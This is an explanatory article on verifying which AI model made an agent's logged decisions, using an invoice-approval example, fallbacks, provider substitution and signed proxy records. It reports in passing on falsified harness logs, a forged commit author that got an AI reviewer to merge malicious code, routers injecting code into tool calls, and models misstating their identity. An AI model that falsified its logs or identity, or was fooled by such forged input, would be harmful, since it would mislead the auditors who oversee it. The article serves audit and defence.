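# Attesting which AI model made an agent's decision

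## What an agent's log says about its model

An AI agent combines a language model with software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. Agents usually keep a log of these actions, often including the name of the model that chose each one. In most cases that name is a self-report, meaning that the agent or software under its owner's control wrote it and nobody else checked it. Model attestation provides evidence for the name, in the form of a signed statement by an identified party about something it observed or measured.

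Auditors need the model's name to make sense of what an agent did. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of agents that trade on financial markets, describes an auditor who reruns a flagged decision and gets a different answer. The cause could be a newer model version, a changed input, or the randomness in how language models choose among likely words. The auditor can't tell which unless the record includes the model version and its configuration.

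### From the invoice to the log entry

Take an accounts agent at a medium-sized company. It reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with purchase orders, and can call a tool named `approve_invoice`. Company rules allow only models of family A to approve invoices, because those are the models the finance team has tested. One afternoon the agent approves an invoice for 4,800 euros, and the log entry reads, in part, "model: A-large-2". (All the model names in this example are invented.)

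The harness is the program that sends requests to the model and carries out its tool calls. It builds a request containing the company's instructions, the text of the invoice, a description of each tool, and the name of the requested model. The request first passes through a transport proxy, a program on the network path that sees traffic in both directions. It then reaches a router, an outside service that forwards requests and often chooses among several models. The router sends the request to a provider, which runs the model. Many agents have no proxy or router and send requests directly to the provider.

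The model can't approve anything itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own" and only emits a structured request, the tool call. The sample response in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has a field near the top with the model's name and a later block with the call's identifier, the tool's name and its arguments. For the invoice, the block would hold `approve_invoice`, an invoice number and the amount. A model turn is one request to the model and the complete response to it.

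The response comes back through the router and the proxy. The harness reads the tool call, runs `approve_invoice` in the accounting system and gets a confirmation. It then sends a second request with the conversation so far plus the result, and the model replies with a sentence for the human reader. So a single approval takes two model turns, only the first of which contains the decision, and the same model need not have produced both. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and the harness only reads the outcome.)

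Finally, the harness writes the log entry. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for such records. In April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in development, gave the record of a model call separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. The record of a tool's execution had neither field. It listed the tool's name, the call's identifier and, optionally, the arguments and result. Under that format, if a log line names A-large-2 beside an approved invoice, the harness's developers combined the two by copying the model's name from elsewhere.

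An agent's log also has no independent counterpart by default, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out, so nothing outside the agent backs up the entry. Holmwood (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how far such a log can differ from what happened by recording the same tool calls on the network, in the harness's own log and in the operating system. After Holmwood altered the harness on a test machine, its log gave a false file name while the other two records gave the true one. After a different alteration, the network record and the harness log agreed, but both were wrong about which file the command had touched. Holmwood changed file names rather than model names, but a model name in the same log is no better protected.

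### Requested, reported and served model

The requested model is the one specified in the harness's request. The reported model is the one listed in the response. The served model is the one that computed the response. A log with a single "model" field doesn't distinguish between them.

The requested, reported and served models can all differ for the 4,800-euro invoice. Suppose the harness requests A-large-2. That model is over its usage limit, so the router moves to the next model on its list, A-small-2, and picks a provider that offers it. To save money, the provider serves B-medium-1 but reports it as A-small-2. The log entry is "A-large-2" because the harness copied the name from its own settings. If the harness had copied the name from the response, the entry would be "A-small-2", which matches the router's choice but not the model that ran. Both names belong to family A, so a check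 on either would accept the approval, even though a B model made the decision, against the company's rules.

Substitution, meaning an answer from a model other than the one requested or named, often happens openly, unlike in that story, where the provider acts dishonestly. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes a router that by default tries the next model on the customer's list after any error, including downtime, rate limits and moderation flags. The response names the model the router used. One code sample lists a Claude model first and a different developer's model second, so an ordinary fallback can switch model families.

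Providers also switch models. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* told users of GPT-5.3-Codex that automated monitors would send suspicious cybersecurity traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that request logs would show which model had responded. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents an optional feature that lets the service retry a request on another Claude model when a safety classifier declines it, and name that model in the response. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model if they have the option switched on.

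A response can contain more than one model name even when nobody has falsified it. If the classifier triggers a switch to another model while a response is streaming, the opening message has already named the requested model, and the new model's name comes later in the stream. Anthropic tells developers to read the serving model from those later parts. A harness that logs the first name it receives will record the wrong model. The text before the switch also came from a different model than the text after it, so no single model name is correct for the whole turn.

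*Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its model-testing tool Inspect, says that Inspect records which model served each generation. That is better than logging the requested model, but a program that calls a remote model can identify the model only from the response. It therefore records the reported model, which may differ from the served model that the company's rule about invoices concerns.

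### How much a name pins down

"A-large-2" looks exact. How exact it is depends on what the issuer of the name has promised to keep fixed.

The least specific logs identify only the provider, not which of its models answered. Even the provider is sometimes a guess. OpenTelemetry asks logging software to name the provider to its "best knowledge" and warns that the actual provider may differ, because many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format.

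A model family is a set of models that a policy treats alike, defined by a list that someone maintains. The invoice rule needs only the family, which doesn't specify the model's size or age. Only the list's maintainer can settle some questions about membership, such as whether A-large-2 still belongs to family A after a customer trains it further on their own data.

A version name identifies one release, but it may not identify the exact weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID refers to one unchanging snapshot. For some older models, the company also accepts shorter aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which point to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. If a log records only an alias, the reader can't tell from it which snapshot answered on a given day. A full ID identifies the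 snapshot, but the reader still has to trust the provider that the ID matches the weights.

Someone who has the weights file can identify it exactly by computing a fingerprint of its contents, but the fingerprint doesn't show how the provider ran the model. Providers often round the weights to fewer bits to save memory (quantization), and they can do this after loading the original file, which leaves the file's fingerprint unchanged. For models with downloadable weights, OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* lists precisions from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point, plus "unknown", and warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts. By default, the router picks a provider for each request based on price, speed and reliability, so two invoices sent a minute apart could go to the same named model at different precisions.

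The most specific identification covers the weights, numerical precision and settings, such as the prompt template and the amount of randomness in choosing words. Even this doesn't guarantee the same answer twice, because randomness can change the output. Anthropic also notes that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while a model's ID and weights stay the same, occasionally with small differences in behaviour.

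For the invoice rule, none of this precision matters much. For an auditor trying to reproduce the decision, nearly all of it does.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, from a one-line tool call to a huge file of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing 4,800 to 4,801 in the input gives an unrelated hash, and there is no practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A record can therefore store the hash of a response instead of the response itself, and anyone who later obtains the response can check that it matches byte for byte. However, a hash does not always hide its input. If the input is only a short phrase with an amount in it, a reader can hash the phrase with every plausible amount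 and see which hash matches.

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Software computes the signature from the data and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this data, but not that the data is true. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) stresses this distinction for agents' records in general. For example, the harness can put a valid signature on "model: A-large-2" while it is actually running B-medium-1.

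Signatures protect single records, but an auditor also wants to know that nobody has removed or rewritten entries in the log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs on four levels of protection. The first level has none. The second prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, but doesn't tie them together cryptographically. The third links each entry to its neighbours with hashes, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. The fourth has signed entries or batches. Only two of the existing approaches surveyed in the paper offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Added delay is probably not the reason. The paper cites Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls.

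A hash chain has a gap, which is that whoever owns the log can alter entry 50 and recompute every hash after it. The change comes to light only if someone else kept a later hash. Stronger append-only logs close this gap by regularly publishing a signed hash, the root, that covers every entry so far. They build the root as a tree. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and H standing for the hash function, the root is

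H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

Suppose the invoice approval is the third entry. To prove that it is in the log, the log's keeper provides an inclusion proof, which consists of h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The verifier, meaning whoever checks the evidence before relying on it, hashes the approval record to get h₃, combines it with h₄, combines the result with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the outcome with the published root. The proof stays small as the log grows, with about 20 hashes for a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without altering any earlier entry. Outsiders still have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest keeper could show different versions of the log to different audiences.

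An inclusion proof covers only what someone entered in the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a case where the agent's log records three emails but an independent mail gateway shows four. Hashing on the agent's side could not recover the fourth email, because the agent's log has no record of it.

### Who could misstate the model

How hard it is to put a false model name into the record depends on what access a party already has. The operator, the company that runs the agent, doesn't need to break in, because it writes the records used to audit it and may also sign them. The provider can similarly misreport which model it served, since customers can't see what its computers are running unless special hardware reports it. An outsider has to gain access first (Holmwood's tests assumed an attacker with full control of the machine).

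| Party | How a false name could get into the record | What the party would have to control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model writes a wrong name in its text and the harness copies it, or the agent edits the log with one of its tools | A log field that the harness fills from model output, or write access to the log or the harness |
| Operator | Staff set the harness to log "A-large-2" whatever the response names | The harness, the log and any signing key kept with them, all of which it already has |
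| Router | It sends the request to B-medium-1 and writes "A-large-2" into the response | The responses that pass through it, which it already has unless the provider signs them |
| Provider | It runs B-medium-1, or a heavily quantized copy of A-large-2, under the name A-large-2 | Its own servers, which it already has |
| Outsider | An attacker alters the harness, changes responses on their way back, or signs false records | A machine belonging to one of the other parties, a place on the network path together with a certificate the harness trusts, or a stolen signing key |

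## Finding out where the model name in a log came from

The log entry for the 4,800-euro invoice reads "model: A-large-2". That name probably came from one of five places, and how reliable it is depends on which one.

An auditor who can read the harness's code can look up the line that fills in the field. If the code isn't available, the auditor can run the harness against a stand-in server that returns an ordinary response naming an invented model, say "test-model-9". If the log then reads "test-model-9", the harness copies the name from the response, and if it still reads "A-large-2", the name comes from the harness's own settings.

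| Where the name came from | Who writes it | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to "which model are you?" | The model, as generated text | Training data, a system prompt, even the language of the question |
| The harness's settings | The operator or the harness's developers | An alias that now points elsewhere, an override, a fallback further along |
| The model field in the response | The provider, or a router passing the response on | A provider or router that misreports the model |
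| A profile field | A person | A change of model that the person missed or kept quiet about |
| A credit line in a code commit | The harness, or anyone who can make a commit | A fixed template, a later edit, a forgery |

### The model's own answer

A language model generates its answer to "which model are you?" as it does any other answer, from patterns learned in training and the current prompt. It has no internal label to look up, so a harness that takes the model name in its log from that answer is recording a guess.

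When a model is asked what it is, its answer is often a good guess. *Who do LLMs self identify as* surveyed 190 models, asking each one eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, with no system prompt, for a total of 320 answers per model. The survey counted an answer as wrong only if it named a different model family. About 60% of the models gave at least one wrong answer, but the median model gave at most three (under 1%). The rate across all models was about 8% because some were wrong most of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, and those answers included more than a dozen identities. The wrong answers from Kimi K2 and K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were more consistent, and about 95% or more of them were "Claude".

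Error rates also varied by language. Claude Opus 4.8 made mistakes only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models made none in Chinese and many in Korean, Russian and Spanish. English had the lowest error rate overall, so an auditor who tests only in English will probably underestimate the error rate in other languages.

These numbers are partly circular because the survey's author ran ten of the models directly but had to rely on providers to identify the other 180. If a provider had served Qwen under another name, the correct answer "I'm Qwen" would have counted as an error.

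Harder questioning produces more wrong names. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid the question of which model was answering inside detective stories and museum labels, and had another model press for an answer up to three times. Across 16 models, the share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82%, the highest being for MiniMax-M2.5. These percentages are approximate, because an AI judge gave all the verdicts and a manual check found it inconsistent in separating direct false claims from hedged ones. In *Just Ask* (2026), AI agents tried to extract hidden instructions from 41 models, and 11 of those models claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI.

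A correct answer about a model's family doesn't establish its version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Their answers gave the correct family in 314 of 320 trials but never the exact model name.

Training data explains much of the confusion. For a while after its release, ChatGPT was nearly the only example of an AI assistant that other models could learn from, so they tended to say that OpenAI had made them. *Some models don't identify with their official name* suggests that this effect is fading as the data includes more assistants, but also becoming more complicated.

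Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can also pass on the other model's name. According to the same post, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Users have reported that the newer Kimi K3 introduces itself as Claude. But *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that telling Kimi it was Claude didn't change its style or behaviour, so Kimi may have picked up the name without a separate Claude character. Distillation seems unlikely to explain the cases where Claude claimed to be Qwen or DeepSeek.

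Developers may be able to train the errors away. The rate of direct false claims in Krishna and Jain's test fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect the developers trained the newer versions harder on their own identity, but they haven't tested this.

A system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, can override what the model learned about its identity. *The Aria test analyzing identity robustness of SOTA models* told models "You are Aria" and then asked who they were, and most said Aria. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the name in its ordinary mode but rejected it in its thinking mode. If a harness's system prompt contains "You are A-large-2", the model's answer just repeats the harness's setting.

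Some providers add hidden system prompts. The 190-model survey screened for these by sending the word "hi" and checking how many tokens, or word fragments, the provider counted. A count above ten suggested hidden text. No provider passed for 58 of the 238 models available through OpenRouter.

When a model's answer about its identity doesn't match the model the user selected, the cause is hard to determine. In January 2026, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool selected Claude Opus 4.5, asked the model what it was, and got "Claude Sonnet 4". The user's forum post, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), suggests that either the tool wasn't running Opus or its interface was showing the wrong model. The post doesn't mention a third possibility, that Opus was running but output the wrong name.

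A right answer may also be worth less than it seems. Suppose A-large-2 says it belongs to family A in 99 of 100 answers, and B-medium-1, trained partly on A's outputs, does so in 60. Then hearing "I'm an A model" favours A by only 99 to 60. With a system prompt that makes both models say it every time, the answer is worth nothing. (Auditors do use questions to identify models, but they compare patterns over many answers instead of trusting the name.)

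### The name in the harness's settings

A name copied from the settings shows which model the operator meant to use, but sometimes only roughly, because the setting is an alias. *Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing* (2026) requested "opus" in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. The tool changed this to claude-opus-5 at run time, and the session logs kept the full name.

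*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) sets out rules of evidence for identifying the model behind a logged name. A family nickname or a changeable alias is insufficient. The preferred evidence is the requested name, the name the provider resolved it to, the time, and the endpoint (the address that received the request). If the resolved name is missing, the audit limits claims about the specific model but doesn't conclude that the wrong model ran.

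Settings can also fail to reach the request. *Roller* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared settings with captured requests across 196 combinations of harness, model and reasoning level, and found that they clearly conflicted in eight. One run was set to use DeepSeek V4 Flash with low reasoning effort, but all three outgoing requests specified "high". The agent still completed the task, so the result did not reveal the mismatch. These conflicts concerned reasoning effort, not the model's name, but the harness has to pass both settings into the request.

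Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) used this kind of evidence carefully in *EnvOS*, which tested whether agents notice when information changes mid-task, for example when a clinic moves a vaccination session to another site. Their archive has 82 runs with 2,548 model steps for which they describe the set-up in detail. Each step started a fresh copy of Claude Code and passed it the full name of the requested model. Claude Code then emitted a start-up event with a model field, which matched the request on every step (1,148 for Claude Opus 5, 1,267 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 133 for Claude Fable 5.1).

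Kadu and colleagues explain that the field behind these 2,548 matches is the tool's own report of the model it was configured to call, and "not a server attestation". The archive's model label for each run also agrees in all 82 cases, but it adds no evidence because the harness derives it from the same start-up events. The match does rule out some faults, such as Claude Code ignoring the requested name and loading a default, but not the possibility that a different model answered the request.

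The responses had a model field, but the EnvOS harness neither read nor saved it, so the paper lists server-side evidence of the model's identity as unavailable. The team was strict about much else, recording a SHA-256 hash of the Claude Code program and writing separate code to recheck whether each of the 82 runs was valid. Saving one more field per response would have given the team the reported model as well as the requested one.

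### The model field in the response

The provider writes this field in its response, and a router can rewrite it on the way back. Because the field comes from outside the harness, it can reveal a model switch that the harness didn't request.

Fallbacks and rerouting at OpenRouter, OpenAI and Anthropic make such switches routine. OpenRouter and Anthropic name the new model in the response, so a harness that copies the model name from there can record it, but one that copies the name from its own settings will keep logging the old model.

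The field does not reveal a switch that the provider hides. *Forty Questions* (2026) looked for such switches by comparing one-word answers from 96 endpoints, each offering a named model, with profiles of 94 known models. It matched 92 of the endpoints to the model they claimed. Of the other four, one sold as Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, and one sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash looked like Qwen 3.8 27B, from a different company. The DeepSeek result changed between runs, as did the result for a Mistral endpoint, so according to the study, neither should be taken to identify the model actually served. Even if all four were real substitutions, the name would have been right at about 96% of the endpoints on the day of the test.

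That is reassuring about the average endpoint, but an auditor usually deals with one particular provider. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) considers companies that host other developers' downloadable models. Their customers can't know whether they are getting the named model or a modified, distilled or substituted version. Capturing the traffic doesn't solve this. Roller can save the outgoing request and the model name the provider declares, but Liu and colleagues point out that showing how the service routed the request internally requires separate evidence.

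### A profile field typed by the operator

Some platforms show a model name that a person has typed into an agent's profile page. *A US export directive swapped the model running me*, a post by Easton, describes what happened to one such field in June 2026. The post is written in the voice of an AI agent called ColonistOne, whose operator is in the UK.

By its account, Anthropic received a US export-control directive on June 12 and disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. The post quotes a statement in which Anthropic describes the order as suspending access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", and adds that its other models were unaffected. It also says that Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied at once, and that Bloomberg, CNBC and Axios covered the story. (The Fable line was in use again by September, when Kadu and colleagues,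 who work in Bangalore, ran their tests on Fable 5.1.)

ColonistOne had been running on Fable 5. Its operator told it that it was now on Claude Opus 4.8, and its profile has a `current_model` field for this information. The field is unsigned and has no supporting evidence that an outsider could check. According to the post, the whole chain of evidence is that the operator told the agent, the agent believed it, and the agent told its readers.

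The shutdown gives outsiders a little independent evidence, but only about which model the agent wasn't using. If Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 for everyone, ColonistOne couldn't still be running on it. Its operator could have chosen any other model, and the shutdown doesn't confirm that the agent ever ran on Fable 5.

A profile field also describes the agent rather than its individual actions. When the operator changes the field from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, everything the agent wrote using Fable 5 is labeled with the wrong model. Easton points out that the model can change between the third and ninth messages of a conversation, and concludes that each message needs its own evidence of which model wrote it. The accounts agent likewise needs evidence for each approval, because its rule concerns the model that approved a particular invoice.

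### A credit line in a code commit

Coding agents often add a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" to the message of a commit, which is a saved set of changes in the version-control program Git. The line is ordinary text. The harness usually inserts it from a template, but the developer can edit or delete it before committing, and any script with permission to commit can add the same line to code that no model has touched.

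In April 2026, researchers at Manifold Security used two Git configuration commands to put a well-known developer's name on a malicious commit. An automated reviewer running on Claude recognised the name, then approved and merged the code. A false model name is just as easy to type, so software that trusts one could be misled in the same way.

Even an accurate credit line is vague. "Claude" could mean any of a dozen models, and one commit can contain the work of many model turns, including some by a fallback model. Some developers use a script that adds the exact model and session number to each commit. This works if the script gets the session number from the agent making the commit. If it instead takes the number from the most recently changed session file while two agents are working, it may credit one agent's code to the other.

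Git can also sign commits. A signature can show that a commit came from the account set up for a certain agent, but it doesn't show which model the agent was calling at the time.

### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the company claims that a family A model chose every invoice approval in March and offers the agent's log as proof. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* contains a short argument about what such a log can establish.

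A rule for judging a claim from a set of records can return "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The argument uses two possible histories that leave exactly the same records, with the claim true in the first and false in the second.

1. The rule reads only the records, so it must return the same verdict for both histories.
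2. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
4. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable".

The paper applies this argument to missing actions. If an agent leaves an unauthorised email out of its log, the log looks the same as if the agent had never sent the email.

Applying the argument to model names extends the paper's case. The paper assumes that a company may leave actions out of its log but never records one that didn't happen. In the invoice example, the logged action took place, and only the model's name is false. The extension must therefore assume that a harness can log the wrong model name, which can happen through an ordinary fallback. The four steps still hold because they require only identical records and a claim that is true in one history and false in the other.

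| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | A-large-2 | A-large-2 |
| Model that answered | A-large-2 | B-medium-1 |
| Tool call | `approve_invoice`, 4,800 euros | `approve_invoice`, 4,800 euros |
| Log entry | "model: A-large-2" | "model: A-large-2" |
| Company's claim | True | False |

Both models could plausibly produce the same tool call, because an invoice number and an amount leave little room for differences in style. Signing the log doesn't help either, since the harness would sign the same entry whichever model made the call. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

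This standard may be too strict, since a sound rule is never wrong and real auditors accept some risk of error. "Undecidable" also doesn't mean that the two histories are equally likely. If the company had no fallback configured and A-large-2 was available all month, the first history is much more plausible. But an auditor learns those facts from the router's settings and the provider's service records, not from the log.

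The argument also matters less when disproving the claim. If the company's log listed "B-medium-1" beside an approval, an auditor would have good reason to take the entry seriously, because companies rarely invent evidence against themselves. An outdated setting could still have produced it.

To tell the two histories apart, the auditor needs a record that would differ between them. The easiest one to keep is the model field from the response, saved next to the tool call. If the router named B-medium-1 in its response, the two logs would then differ. But the operator could still edit that field, so a record of each turn signed by a transport proxy outside the operator's control would be stronger evidence. Neither record would help if the provider had served B-medium-1 but reported A-large-2, because the response would then name A-large-2 in both histories.

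## Signing the model's turn at a proxy

Because a transport proxy carries traffic in both directions, it can record model names without relying on the harness. The operator points the harness at the proxy's address instead of the provider's, and the proxy forwards the traffic over its own encrypted connection to the provider. The proxy handles the text unencrypted, so it can read the model's name as well as any confidential content, such as company invoices.

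For each model turn, the proxy takes seven steps:

1. It connects to the provider's server and checks the server's certificate, which ties a public key to a domain name. If the name isn't on the proxy's list of allowed endpoints, the proxy sends nothing.
2. It forwards the request and keeps a copy.
3. It passes the response back to the harness and keeps a copy of that too.
4. It puts both copies into a fixed byte form, so that the same data always gives the same bytes, and computes a SHA-256 hash of each.
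5. It writes a record containing the two hashes, the reported model, the endpoint, the time, the session and a one-time number, called a nonce.
6. It signs the record with its private key.
7. It appends the signed record to an append-only log.

If the proxy didn't check the provider's certificate, an attacker who redirected the company's traffic could answer in the provider's place, and the proxy would sign the attacker's answer. But the check leaves no evidence that the proxy could show an auditor later, so the auditor has to rely on the proxy's signed statement.

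Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, built a gateway that follows nearly the same steps. It checks the server's host name, the port and the start of the path before sending any part of the request, and repeats the check for every retry or redirect. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) specifies a signed object that a provider or gateway can attach to an ordinary API response. A harness can mark the signature as required, and a service that can't sign should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

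### The record for the 4,800-euro invoice

Suppose again that the harness requests A-large-2, the router falls back to A-small-2, and a dishonest provider runs B-medium-1 under that name. The proxy's record of the turn that approved the invoice could look like this, with the hashes, nonce and signature shortened.

| Field | Value | Where the proxy gets it |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | 1 | Its own software; fixes the rules for hashing and signing |
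| `session` | accounts-0312-17 | The harness |
| `turn`, `attempt` | 1, 1 | Its own count |
| `nonce` | Zk3v… | The harness, or an auditor who wants a fresh record |
| `endpoint` | https://router.example/v1/messages | The connection whose certificate it checked |
| `requested_model` | A-large-2 | The request |
| `reported_models` | A-small-2 | The response |
| `request_hash` | 5e0c… | Computed from the request |
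| `response_hash` | b91f… | Computed from the response |
| `complete` | true | The end marker in the response |
| `received_at` | 2026-03-12T14:07:31Z | Its own clock |
| `key_id` | proxy-key-3 | Its own settings |
| `signature` | mG4t… | Computed from all the fields above |

An auditor can now see that the log entry "A-large-2" was wrong about the reported model. B-medium-1 is not in the record because no data the proxy received included that name. The recorded endpoint is the router's address because the proxy connected to the router. It would be the provider's address only if the proxy connected to the provider directly.

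An auditor who trusts the proxy can tell from the signature that the proxy received these bytes from this endpoint and that they included this model's name, but not which model computed them. Wang and Tian state the same limit for their gateway, whose security proofs cover the calls it makes but not what the provider runs under the model name.

An auditor who doesn't trust the proxy learns only that whoever holds proxy-key-3 signed these fields. Chueayen (2026) changed the wording on this point in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, a draft format also called AI Attestation Receipts. In the July version, a receipt lets outsiders verify "what was decided", which the August version narrows to what the issuer's signing key "attested was decided".

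The auditor also needs to get the proxy's public key from somewhere other than the record. Otherwise, anyone could generate a key pair, sign a false record and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would verify. The proxy also supplies the record's timestamp, so the signature alone doesn't prove when the record was made. But if outsiders saw a log root covering the record on 13 March, the record existed by then. If somebody steals the key in April, the auditor can still tell that the record predates the theft.

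### Giving the same JSON the same bytes

Most model APIs exchange data as JSON, a text format that allows many spellings of the same content. These two lines mean the same thing to nearly any program:

`{"invoice": "F-2071", "amount": 4800.00}`

`{"amount":4800,"invoice":"F-2071"}`

Their hashes are completely different, so if the proxy hashes the first and the company's database stores the second, an auditor who hashes the database copy will get a mismatch and may suspect tampering.

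The usual remedy is a canonical form, a single agreed way to write each piece of data. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines one for JSON. It removes spaces between elements, sorts the field names, and writes each number in one way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Both invoice lines become the second one. Guan's AEX uses this form for everything it hashes.

Canonical JSON can lose information in long numbers. The scheme treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which can't represent every integer above about 9 quadrillion. The invoice numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993, for example, become the same number and produce the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend sending such numbers as text. Text can cause a different problem, because the scheme leaves characters unchanged. Unicode can store the "é" in a supplier's name as one character or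 as an "e" plus an accent, and a program that converts one to the other changes the hash.

The AI Attestation Receipts draft defines its own canonical form. Common programs switch to exponents at different points when writing very large or small numbers, so the draft bars issuers from signing any number below 0.0001, or 10²¹ and above, that would need an exponent. If a request might contain such a number, the issuer should round it before hashing. An auditor who holds the original request must then round it the same way.

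Such disagreements occur in practice. Ghosh (2026) tested two separately written verifiers for *PCM*, a protocol that lets AI agents attach evidence to their messages. The verifiers disagreed on five of 879 messages, all containing the number 1e400, which is too large for a 64-bit value. One read it as infinity and the other reported an error. Ghosh changed the specification so that both must reject it.

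A proxy can avoid most of this by hashing the exact bytes. Wang and Tian do this for responses. It works because an encrypted channel delivers the same bytes to the client, which hashes them on arrival, but it fails for anyone who has only a reformatted copy. An auditor may check the record years later against whatever the company kept, so canonical JSON seems safer, with the original bytes also stored where there is room.

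### Responses that arrive in pieces

Model APIs often send a response in small chunks while the model is still generating. To pass each chunk to the harness without delay, the proxy has to forward the beginning of the response before it has received the end. It can't yet sign a hash of the whole response, and signing each chunk separately would let an attacker drop or reorder chunks without invalidating any signature.

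Guan's solution is a running hash that takes in each chunk as it passes. Leaving out some fixed labels, and writing Cᵢ for the i-th chunk in canonical form:

h₀ = SHA-256(r, e)

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, SHA-256(i, Cᵢ))

Here r is the hash of the original request, and e is the hash of the request after any permitted changes, so e equals r if there were none. After the last chunk, n, the signer signs hₙ. Because each value depends on the one before it, hₙ changes if anyone alters, drops, adds or reorders a chunk, or attaches the stream to a different request. The harness does the same calculation on the chunks it receives and compares its result with the signed hₙ.

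A signer can also sign hₖ and the count k partway through the stream, which Guan calls a checkpoint. If the connection fails after chunk 30 and the last checkpoint covered chunk 25, the harness can verify the first 25 chunks and detect that the rest is missing. Without a checkpoint, it can't verify any of the 30 chunks.

Checkpoints are useful for a long written answer but not for the invoice, because a partial call to `approve_invoice` is useless. The rule in Wang and Tian's gateway suits the invoice better. An application may show text as it arrives, but it must hold any irreversible action until the final record has arrived and passed its checks. If the stream breaks off, the gateway doesn't sign a final record.

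A streamed response can begin under one model's name and finish under another's, as happens with Anthropic's fallback feature. A proxy that copies only the first name makes the same mistake as a careless harness and signs the incorrect record. The invoice record therefore uses a `reported_models` field, which lists each name in the order it appeared.

### Retries and permitted changes

When a request times out and the proxy sends it again, both attempts may reach a model, and the second may go to a different one. If the proxy records only the attempt that worked, the record omits the reason for the switch.

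Wang and Tian therefore put every attempt into the signed record, with its route, endpoint and outcome. The client sets the rules in advance, for example "start with A, and use B only if A times out". Under that rule, the client accepts a record showing a timeout at A and then a success at B, but rejects one showing only the success at B. Even though B is an allowed destination, the second record doesn't show why the gateway skipped A. When Wang and Tian simulated a hidden fallback by deleting the failed first attempt from a record, the client rejected the record. Their gateway never switches destinations after sending the client any part of an answer, so one response can't mix the output of two attempts.

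These rules apply only to retries made by the program that signs. In the invoice example, the router sits beyond the proxy and can try three providers while the proxy handles only one request and one answer.

Other programs on the path may change the text for good reasons. The company might run a gateway that removes suppliers' bank details before a request leaves the building. The request that the harness sent then has a different hash from the one that reached the router, and a plain comparison can't distinguish this from an attack. (Attacks of this sort happen. Wang and Tian cite a measurement of 428 routers in which some inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned.)

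In AEX, a program that changes a request signs a short receipt. It contains the hash before the change, the hash after it, and the name of the policy that the program applied. Several receipts form a chain that has to start at the hash of the original request and end at the hash of the request that the service executed. AEX lets the client choose which parts of the request the hash covers:

- the whole request
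- everything except certain named fields
- only certain named fields, including whether each of them is absent

With the last option, a harness that wants no fallback could name the fallback field as one the hash covers, but leave it out of the request. If a gateway then added a fallback model, the request would no longer match its hash.

AEX handles changes to a response in a similar way. The original signer signs a hash of the complete original response, and each program that edits or repackages it adds a receipt. AEX forbids checkpoints here, because a checkpoint on the original stream proves nothing about an edited one. The person checking the chain doesn't need to see the intermediate versions. The chain shows who changed the response and under which policy, but not whether the change was reasonable, so it would still be valid if a trusted gateway rewrote the model's name.

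### Comparing the fields

| | Turn record in the invoice example | AEX | AI Attestation Receipts draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response hash | Yes | Yes | No |
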